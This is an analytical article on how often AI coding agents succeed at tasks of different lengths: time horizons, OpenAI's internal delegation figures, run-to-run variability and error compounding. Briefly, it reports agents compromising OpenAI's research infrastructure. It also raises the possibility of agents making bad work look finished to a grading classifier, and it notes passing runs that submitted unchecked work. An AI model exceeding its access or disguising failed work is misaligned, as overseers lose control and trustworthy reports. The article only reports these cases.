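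The charts also omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users, so a few enthusiasts cannot produce a trend by themselves. With only 50 sessions, a success rate near 50% would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most but not all of their use of agents.

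### Success without help, by task length

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results for two bands in the upper part of the medium-sized range.

| Estimated human time | Success without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success nearly tripled in the shorter band and rose 3.6-fold in the longer one, but an agent working alone in October still succeeded less than half the time in both.

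METR's formula converts these rates into a rough time horizon if each of the two bands is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The March rates give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and a slope b of 1, and the October rates give about 2 hours 13 minutes and a slope of 0.66. The horizon therefore grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the four-month doubling on METR's chart.

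On the same two curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But these values are far below the shorter band, so small errors in the measured success rates change them a lot. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and at 38% it would be under 7 minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would stay between 121 and 141 minutes.

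The September report covers January to July and also found that success rates generally rose. OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so the two sets of figures do not form one series.

### Tasks that succeeded with a person's help

Many sessions succeed after the researcher corrects the agent, but the table does not count these as successes. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that was also true in March under the newer method, researchers and agents together finished more than 26% of the longer tasks that month, compared with the 13% that agents finished alone.

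The 65% of longer tasks counted against the agents in October therefore include some that produced usable work. Some interventions also matter more than others. A researcher might have spent an afternoon fixing a failed repair, or typed one sentence naming the dataset that the original request left out.

Both kinds of intervention are failures for someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight. But a researcher who checks on it every half hour would hardly mind the second kind, and an agent that needs one sentence from a person in the middle of a day's work still saves most of the day.

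OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition includes human direction and doesn't specify a success rate.

Anthropic measures delegation differently. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. The two companies' agents can't be ranked from these figures, because a session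 with three corrections might count as led by Claude at Anthropic but would not count as an unaided success at OpenAI.

### Watching training runs and writing serving code

Success varied more by kind of work than by length. EconoTimes reports that from August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce models) for problems. They did so on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs the finished model and delivers its replies to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the inference and serving work as complex coding tasks.

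An agent that monitors a run reads logs and compares them with what a healthy run looks like, often without having to change any code. Serving code has to give correct results and run fast on many machines at once, so a change that works in a small trial can still fail in use. Task length may also explain part of the difference, if checks on a run are mostly short jobs and changes to serving code are mostly long ones.

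A separate OpenAI project shows how much work can remain after an agent has found a fault. Its "Performance Factory" sends Codex agents to investigate changes that have made ChatGPT slower. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause* (2026) combines OpenAI's own account with figures that the company's performance team gave to VentureBeat:

| Stage, over a little more than three months | Number |
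|---|---|
| Investigations | more than 1,700 |
| Root cause found | more than 600 |
| Fix proposed | about 400 |
| Shipped fixes that agents' suggestions influenced or matched | about 50 |
| Shipped exactly as Codex wrote them | about 15 |

Engineers shipped fewer than 4% of the proposed fixes unchanged, but the rest were not necessarily failures. Engineers may not yet have decided on some proposals, and they may have rejected others because the slowdown was too small to matter. Maintainers in METR's study similarly rejected working code that they did not want in their projects. OpenAI's engineers also needed the diagnosis far more often than the code. An agent that identifies the faulty change saves them a search even if they then write a different fix.

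In interviews, OpenAI's researchers made similar complaints about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop", a common term for careless machine-made work. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage over AI in coming up with ideas.

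In a survey of 101 people, which posed the choice as a hypothetical, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. A tool that fails half the time can still be very valuable if its users can spot the failures easily. A researcher running four agents, for example, can discard two bad results and still benefit from the other two.

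### Whether the models got better

The rise from 23% to 46% may not be entirely due to better models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Researchers learn from experience which tasks agents do well, and the success rate will rise if they stop delegating the ones that always fail.

This effect could be large because success rates differ so much between kinds of work. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even though the agents had not changed. According to the September report, monitoring was one of the most noticeable increases in agents' work between January and August.

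OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work, which would lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length removes part of the problem, but tasks of equal length can still differ in difficulty. OpenAI could separate the causes by giving March's tasks to October's agents and having one classifier judge both sets of results. The Rundown AI pointed out that in the September data, OpenAI was describing its own operations without a controlled comparison.

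Agents also used far more computation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day at list prices by mid-August, and $2,400 by October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Use had already been growing before then. OpenAI found that median use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

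A larger budget can raise success without a better model. If one attempt succeeds 23% of the time, an agent that can make two independent attempts and recognise a good one succeeds 1 − 0.77², or 41%, of the time, which is most of the way from 23% to 46%. Real attempts are less independent than this, and recognising the good one is often the hard part. OpenAI lists several possible causes of the higher value of usage, including more activity, more expensive models, and changes in model behaviour and harnesses. Any of these could also have affected the success rate.

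Much of the additional computation may have gone to running more tasks. In October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that the November charts showed steep rises in agent use and lines of code per person, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Experiments need scarce computing power, so their number is a poor measure of how well agents do individual tasks, but it does show that doubling the success rate need not double research output.

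On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and research teams had to rearrange their work around them. If the restrictions hindered the agents, the October figures understate how much the models improved.

The classifier can also make mistakes, but constant error rates would not create the rise. If it always missed one success in ten and accepted one failure in ten, the measured improvement would be only 80% as large as the real one. The classifier could show a false rise if newer agents were better at making bad work look finished, but this effect would have to be very large to explain the whole increase. If the true success rate had stayed at 20% and the classifier recognised nine successes in ten, it would have had to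 accept about 6% of failures in March and 35% in October to produce the published figures.

Better models probably account for a good part of the change. The rise appears in both bands, and METR saw rapid progress over a similar period on tasks that did not depend on what researchers chose to delegate. How much of the change is due to better models cannot be determined from OpenAI's figures alone. That matters less to a research manager who wants to know what the model, harness, budget and experienced users can do together.

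### Horizons on benchmarks and at work

Google has started to publish comparable data in the model card for Gemini 4, which describes the model and its test results. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who had earlier taken a sceptical view of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), used both companies' data to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly wrong. He compared the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside each company with the length implied by benchmarks and forecasts.

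| Expected 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each company's own models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the leading models on September 1, 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is consistent with the 16 minutes calculated from the two October success rates, given how rough that calculation is. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them, and that real work is much messier.

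The horizons on the benchmark side of this comparison are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. Naam converted them from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, using an estimated relationship between the index and METR horizons. The two measures tend to move together, but not at the same rate. Epoch AI found that both sped up in 2024, with progress on its index accelerating by 90% and METR's time horizon by only 40%. A conversion fitted to earlier models can therefore be inaccurate for later ones.

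The estimate of 26.7 hours looks too high. With a slope between 0.6 and 0.8, an 80% horizon of that length would correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly 150 to 270 hours. METR's November results suggest a 50% horizon of about one 40-hour working week. With the same slopes, that gives an 80% horizon of 4 to 7 hours, which is 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI's own models is at the upper end of this range, and the ratio of 133 is far outside it. Part of the larger ratio may also reflect one developer's lead over another, since OpenAI's researchers may not have been using the leading model on a given date. Critics raised this point about Anthropic, and Naam replies in an addendum.

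A gap of 20 or 30 times would still be very large, but much of it may come from measuring different people's time. METR's hours are for people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a two-hour task at OpenAI could take 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. That would explain most or nearly all of the gap, but familiarity with the code would explain none of it if the classifier estimates a newcomer's time.

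Both sides of the comparison use an 80% threshold, which tends to exaggerate differences. At 50%, METR's figure of a working week is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's rates. At 80%, the result also depends on how many tasks were impossible, an objection that Naam's critics raised too. A task may be impossible because the agent lacks permission to open a file, or because the hardware can't deliver the speed-up a researcher asked for. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That raises the odds it needs on the possible tasks from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. With a slope of 0.66, it reaches those odds only on tasks about an eighth as long. The same 15% would reduce the 50% horizon only to about 60% of its value.

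OpenAI and METR also define success differently. OpenAI counts a task against the agent if a researcher had to step in, even over a detail the request left out. METR gives the agent complete instructions and accepts whatever passes an automatic check, including code that maintainers would reject. Both differences make METR's benchmark horizon longer relative to the horizon for OpenAI's delegated work. The choice of tasks could affect the comparison in either direction, because researchers may keep their hardest problems for themselves or delegate whatever they least want to do.

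Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to assume that researchers can leave an agent unsupervised on a job as long as its benchmark horizon. They are weaker evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks, because different human baselines, a few impossible jobs and a stricter rule about help could together produce a thirtyfold gap between two accurate measurements.

Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. Differences in definition cannot explain the slower growth if they stayed the same over that period, because they would affect only the horizon's level. The small rise from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October also supports his claim, but a change of three percentage points in one success rate would turn it into either faster growth or a decline. The 50% workplace horizon, for which the data are much more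 reliable, grew almost as fast as METR's.

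## Running the same task several times

An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. GPT-5 was between these extremes. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each task with mixed results. Its pass@1 is then 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 50%, and its pass^3 is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/8) = 37.5%. Cubing the average success rate gives 12.5%, because that calculation assumes a 50% chance of success on every task.

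| | Every task at 50% | A third always, a third never, a third at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| All three runs succeed | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| At least one of three runs succeeds | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Second run succeeds after a success | 50% | 83% |
| Second run succeeds after a failure | 50% | 17% |
| Third run succeeds after two failures | 50% | 10% |

A failed run is evidence that the agent can't do the task, so retrying helps much less than the average success rate suggests. After two failures, changing the request or the model is usually better than starting a third run. The higher pass^3 applies only to repeats of the same task. An agent given three different two-hour tasks, chosen at random, still completes all three only 12.5% of the time.

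"Always" here means in all of METR's runs, of which there were six to eight per task. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has about an even chance of solving it six times in a row, so agents probably still fail some of the tasks in the top third now and then. A tester would need about 150 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent solves a task at least 98% of the time.

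### The same pattern with other agents

In other repeated tests, many tasks also had the same result every time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent, and *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 as a mid-range model. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code on operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things such as schedules.

| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Always solved | Sometimes | Never |
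|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours | 6 to 8 | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |
| Small agent, 128 coding tasks | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| GLM-5.1, 32 coding scenarios | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 107 planning tasks | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |

The proportions depend on how hard the tasks are for the agent and on the number of runs, since more runs give an unreliable agent more chances to get a different result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 11 of the 34 hardest planning tasks at least once in three runs, but only one in all three.

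In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with each combination of two harnesses and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The strongest model, Devstral-2, solved an average of 63.5% of tasks per run (pass@1) in a minimal harness. Over five runs, it succeeded every time on 49.1% of tasks and at least once on 76.2%. If every task had been equally hard, these figures would have been 10% and 99%.

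Dividing pass^5 by pass@1 gives the chance that an agent will solve a task four more times in a row after solving it once. This is 77% for Devstral-2 and 45% (15.5% divided by 34.4%) for DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model that Bjarnason and colleagues ran in the other harness. The stronger model solved tasks more often and repeated its successes more reliably, though the change of harness may account for some of the difference.

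### Why identical runs end differently

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. Repeated runs with the same input can differ even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work and which other requests they are processing, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable.

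*WatchPoint* (2026) measured how often results changed between runs of the same web-development tasks at temperature 0. Between two runs of MiniMax M2.7, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. For GLM-5, 12.7% did. A task that an agent solves half the time will change between two runs half the time, so a rate of 11.5% could mean that the agent solves about 23% of tasks half the time and gets the same result every time on the rest.

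Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, the model Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, splits long lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and fixed the problem correctly.

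The wording probably mattered mainly because it led to a different first command, whose output went into the prompt for every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues expect such differences to have larger effects in longer runs, but they did not test this, and their harnesses never compacted the conversation.

Token use also varies between runs of the same task. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents repeated each task ten times on the same code, and the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. A user who sets a spending limit from one trial run may therefore cut off later runs that would have succeeded.

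### What repeated runs do to benchmark scores

An agent's overall score varies less between runs than its result on any one task. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 attempted SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, six times and solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks each time. It solved 32.7% of them at least once, so the set of tasks it solved changed considerably between runs.

Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails add nothing to the variation in its score between runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the small agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points over 512 runs. It would have been 1.75 points if every task had been equally hard.

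Even so, the variation is large enough to confuse comparisons between similar models. Over ten repeats, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's best and worst single-run scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. They calculate that reliably detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs per task for each agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which gives agents ten successive requests to change a web application, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 scored within about 0.01 of each other. That gap does not establish which is better, particularly as the open models had only one run.

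However, repeating tasks improves precision less than adding new ones. If tasks split into thirds as they did for GPT-5, running 100 tasks six times each estimates the agent's average success rate on tasks of that kind about as precisely as running 138 tasks once each. This helps explain why METR's confidence intervals are wide despite its repeated runs.

METR's curve fit treats the runs of a task as independent once the task's length is known. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also tried a version in which tasks of the same length could have different success rates. It set the variance of those rates at a tenth of the largest possible value. The split into thirds in GPT-5's results implies a variance of two thirds of that maximum, so this version allowed for much less difference between tasks than METR had seen.

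### Repeated runs on tasks of different lengths

Khanal and colleagues repeated runs on tasks with a wide range of lengths. They wrote 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of four lengths and three kinds of work (software, web research and document processing). Ten openly available models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. Task lengths are estimates of how long a human would take, which the researchers checked against their own times on a sample.

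The evaluation also uses a partial-credit score alongside pass@1. Each task has three to six parts with weights that add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the parts it completes. In one task, a web application fetches a list of orders and then queries the database again for every order. An agent earns 0.25 for finding this problem, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data correct and 0.20 for passing the tests. A run that does everything except pass the tests scores 0.80 but counts as a failure for pass@1.

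These are the averages for all ten models in the basic harness:

| Human time | pass@1, all work | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

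On average, software scores fell by half from the shortest tasks to the longest, while document scores hardly changed. But the average overstates the fall for the better models. On software tasks longer than half an hour, the four strongest models passed 75% to 82% of their runs, and five of the other six passed 21% or less. Each run was also limited to 120,000 input tokens, which may have caused some of the failures on long tasks.

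None of the ten was a leading model. Khanal and colleagues left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, partly because of cost, and expected them to be more reliable. The study is therefore better evidence of how success changes with task length than of how often the best agents succeed.

The paper also reports less about repeatability than its design would allow. Its main results are pass@1 and partial credit, and pass^3 appears only in the released data files. A pass@1 of 50% could come from an agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time or from one whose results on every task vary between runs.

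#### Rankings by length

Khanal and colleagues warn against choosing a model by its results on short tasks, because the rankings change with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass@1 on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but was fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost equal on the shortest tasks, but Llama scored 54.5% on the longest and Qwen scored 34.3%.

GLM's first place means little because the top four models were within two points of each other. Its later fall is larger than chance would easily explain, but it came from web research tasks. On software tasks longer than half an hour, GLM passed 77.3% of runs, more than DeepSeek V3's 74.7%. Llama's lead over Qwen also nearly disappears on software tasks, where Llama passed 12.1% of runs and Qwen passed 11.6%. For someone choosing a coding agent, the kind of task matters more than its length in these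 examples.

#### The variance ratio

Khanal and colleagues measured whether longer tasks make results less predictable by dividing the variance of success across tasks longer than half an hour by the variance across shorter ones. The ratio was 2.37 to 2.60 for the four strongest models and 0.26 to 1.26 for the other six. The researchers conclude that a high ratio is a sign of capability, because weak models fail nearly every long task and so show little variation.

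The ratio of the variance on longer tasks to the variance on shorter ones follows almost entirely from the success rates. A pass-or-fail result with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of its runs on the shorter tasks and 83.2% on the longer ones, so the formula gives a ratio of (0.832 × 0.168) / (0.939 × 0.061), or 2.4, compared with the reported 2.60. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, the formula gives 0.31, compared with the reported 0.26.

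Because the variance is calculated across tasks, the ratio would also be high for an agent that always solved most long tasks and never solved the rest. It can't show whether a second run of the same task would end differently. The advice to prefer models with a high ratio therefore adds little to choosing models with high success on long tasks.

#### The detector of disordered runs

Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop or contradict itself. Their detector calculates the entropy of the last five tool calls:

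H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. The entropy H is zero if all five calls went to one tool and rises as they spread over more tools. The detector flags a run when H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

The two models with the highest partial-credit scores on the longest tasks also had the most flagged runs. The detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on those tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but no more than 4% of any other model's. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control.

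A simpler explanation is that the detector flags ordinary work. With five calls, H exceeds 1.711 only if the agent has used at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again triggers the detector with an entropy of 1.92 bits. Running the same failing command five times gives an entropy of zero, so the detector misses the clearest kind of loop. It may also flag strong models more often because they explore, edit and test in quick succession.

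Checking the detector against runs that people had labelled as meltdowns would help to settle this. Khanal and colleagues left that for future work and set the threshold automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks. Until someone does it, the 19% is better read as a measure of varied tool use than as a rate of breakdown.

A different study also called *AgentLens* (2026) looked for disorder more directly, by comparing runs with successful runs of the same SWE-bench task. Among passing runs, 10.7% showed problems such as blind retries, repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code, or submitting unchecked work. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. A user may reasonably doubt that an agent that passed in this way would succeed again.

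#### Notes that did not help

In the second harness, the agent could save notes, which the software then added to every later prompt. On tasks longer than half an hour, where an agent has more to remember, none of the ten models got a higher partial-credit score with notes. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B's from 0.71 to 0.58, while the other eight lost 0.08 or less.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to the steps and context space that the notes used up. Their tight limits would have made this a bigger problem, so the result is stronger evidence against this simple form of memory under those limits than against notes in general.

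### Whether newer models are more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with each of 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. The tasks came from customer service and general assistance, such as finding information on the web. Agreement between runs improved little from the oldest models to the newest, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

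Newer models may still be better at succeeding every time. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score therefore falls from 1 to 0.

Suppose a newer model always solves 60% of tasks, never solves 10%, and solves the other 30% half the time. Its consistency score would be 0.70, barely higher than the 0.67 from GPT-5's split into thirds, but its pass^3 would be 64% instead of 37.5%. Pass^3 is more useful to someone who wants finished work, because consistent failure has no value to them.

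METR's results for two successive Claude models include some large changes of this kind. METR reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of a public task that involves finding a formula to fit data, while Opus 4.6 passed 83%. Both models failed every run of another task. Gains were similarly large on the four machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. These six are the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully solved, so they don't show whether Opus 4.6 became less reliable on the others.

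### AutoLab: successive models in one harness

Better harnesses may account for some of the progress that METR and OpenAI measured. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by running 17 models in the same harness, Terminus 2, with the same tasks and time limits.

Each of AutoLab's 36 tasks starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Fifteen involve speeding up ordinary software, such as sorting or searching. The others involve algorithmic puzzles, training or running AI models, or code for graphics processors. The time limits apply to the agent, and Xu and colleagues did not time people, so it is unclear how many of the tasks are medium-sized.

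Instead of a pass or fail, a run gets a score from 0 to 1. On the tasks that measure speed, the formula is:

score = ½ × ln(starting time / agent's time) / ln(starting time / reference time)

The reference is a solution written by a person. Matching it earns 0.5, and a run that makes no real improvement scores 0. In one task, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds to calculate attention, a basic operation in language models, and the reference takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of editing and measuring, for a score of about 0.93. Most of the remaining tasks use a linear scale on which matching the reference earns 1.

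#### Gains between versions

Xu and colleagues compared four pairs of successive models from the same developers, with three runs per task.

| Older and newer model | Average score | Average of the best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2 Pro, V2.5 Pro | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.5, K2.6 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| MiniMax M2.5, M2.7 | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, 3.6 Plus | 0.37 to 0.27 | 0.50 to 0.39 |

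The newer version scored higher in three pairs and lower in one. The MiMo, MiniMax and Qwen versions came out only one or two months apart, so large gains were unlikely. Judging by the variation between runs, chance would typically shift the difference between two models by 0.02 to 0.03. MiniMax's gain could be due to chance, but the changes for MiMo and Qwen are probably real, at least on these tasks.

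The gains were also uneven across types of work. Kimi K2.6 improved from 0.37 to 0.52 on ordinary software but fell from 0.46 to 0.42 on training and running AI models. MiMo improved on puzzles but got worse on code for graphics processors. A developer who switches to a newer version may get worse results on their own tasks even if the average score rises.

#### How far the runs agree

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, and varied least between runs. On a typical task, its best and worst runs were 0.18 apart, compared with about 0.34, a third of the scale, for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average scores are higher in Xu and colleagues' stability analysis than in their main results (0.77 versus 0.68 for Opus 4.6), so these gaps may have been measured on only some of the tasks.

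A single run of a task can be misleading. On a puzzle that involved building a very small game-playing program, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 once and zero in the other two runs. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.88 once on a text-search task, but its other two runs averaged about 0.12. Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored zero in all three runs of a signal-processing task, while every other model in the main comparison earned some credit.

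Xu and colleagues examined all 302 zero-score runs by the 11 main models, about a quarter of the total, and found that many resulted from poor use of time. Some agents, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, often used up the time limit without submitting anything. Others, including GPT-5.4, submitted after little exploration. How persistently an agent measured and revised its work predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did.

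#### What one harness can and cannot show

Because the harness did not change, MiMo's gain of 0.08 must have come from the model, chance or the service that ran it, not from better tools or a better stopping rule. METR's trend and OpenAI's record of delegated work can't rule out those last two causes. Keeping the harness fixed also shows that a newer version can be worse, which a comparison of each model in its best harness might hide.

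A gain in one harness may not carry over to another, though. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of the tasks in two other harnesses, pi-mono and a version of mini-swe-agent modified with instructions to keep improving the program. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in the first and 0.64 in the second. The 0.43 difference is about seven times K2.6's gain over K2.5, although the tasks were not quite the same. K2.6 also cost more per run in the second harness ($2.05, compared with $0.40 in the first), so part of the improvement came from doing more work.

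The ranking of the models also changed with the harness. GPT-5.4 was the best of the four in pi-mono, and Kimi K2.6 was the best in mini-swe-agent. Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time in Terminus 2, so its apparent decline could be due to a poor match with that harness. Running both Qwen versions in a second harness would show whether the newer model is worse in general.

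## How small error rates add up over many steps

A software task that takes a person an hour can take an agent 15 to 25 tool calls, and longer tasks can take hundreds. In the simplest model, the agent has to get n steps right, each step succeeds independently with probability r, and no mistake can be repaired. The run then succeeds with probability rⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366). At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

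The number of steps that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s is n = ln s / ln r.

| Errors per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 34 | 11 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 223 |

When the error rate per step, e, is small, the natural log of the success rate per step, r = 1 − e, is close to −e, so the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 0.69 / e steps. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of job it can finish at that success rate.

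People have used this formula to argue both for and against long-running agents. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide that called the current type of language model "doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To have a 50% chance of completing 100, 200 or 400 steps, a model needs an accuracy per step of 99.31%, 99.65% or 99.83% respectively. These small gains would look like stalling progress on a test of single steps, even though the length of job the model can complete doubles each time.

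### Half-lives in human time

Real software tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so it is hard to say what n is. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring length in human time. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

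P(t) = 2^(−t / h50)

The 50% time horizon h50 is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice to complete a two-day task.

Under this model, the 80% and 99% horizons are always fixed fractions of the 50% horizon: 0.32 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) and about a seventieth, respectively. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one parameter fewer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the six, the measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25.

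GPT-5 is further from the prediction. Its first published 50% and 80% horizons were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, whereas a half-life of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The half-life model overestimates GPT-5's success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. It predicts a 74% success rate on one-hour tasks and 9% on eight-hour tasks, compared with 66% and 26% on METR's fitted curve.

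If only GPT-5 had a ratio below 0.32, measurement error could explain it, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 do too. METR's former penalty on steep curves also lowered the ratios. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refitted the original data without that penalty and found a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5, which implies a ratio of 0.29. On METR's enlarged suite, however, the slopes for 19 of the 20 models Zhao analysed imply ratios of 0.25 or less.

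### What differences between tasks explain

One explanation for the low ratios is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this with the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the half-life model. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate falls during the task. The shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this analysis persuaded him to abandon the assumption of a constant rate.

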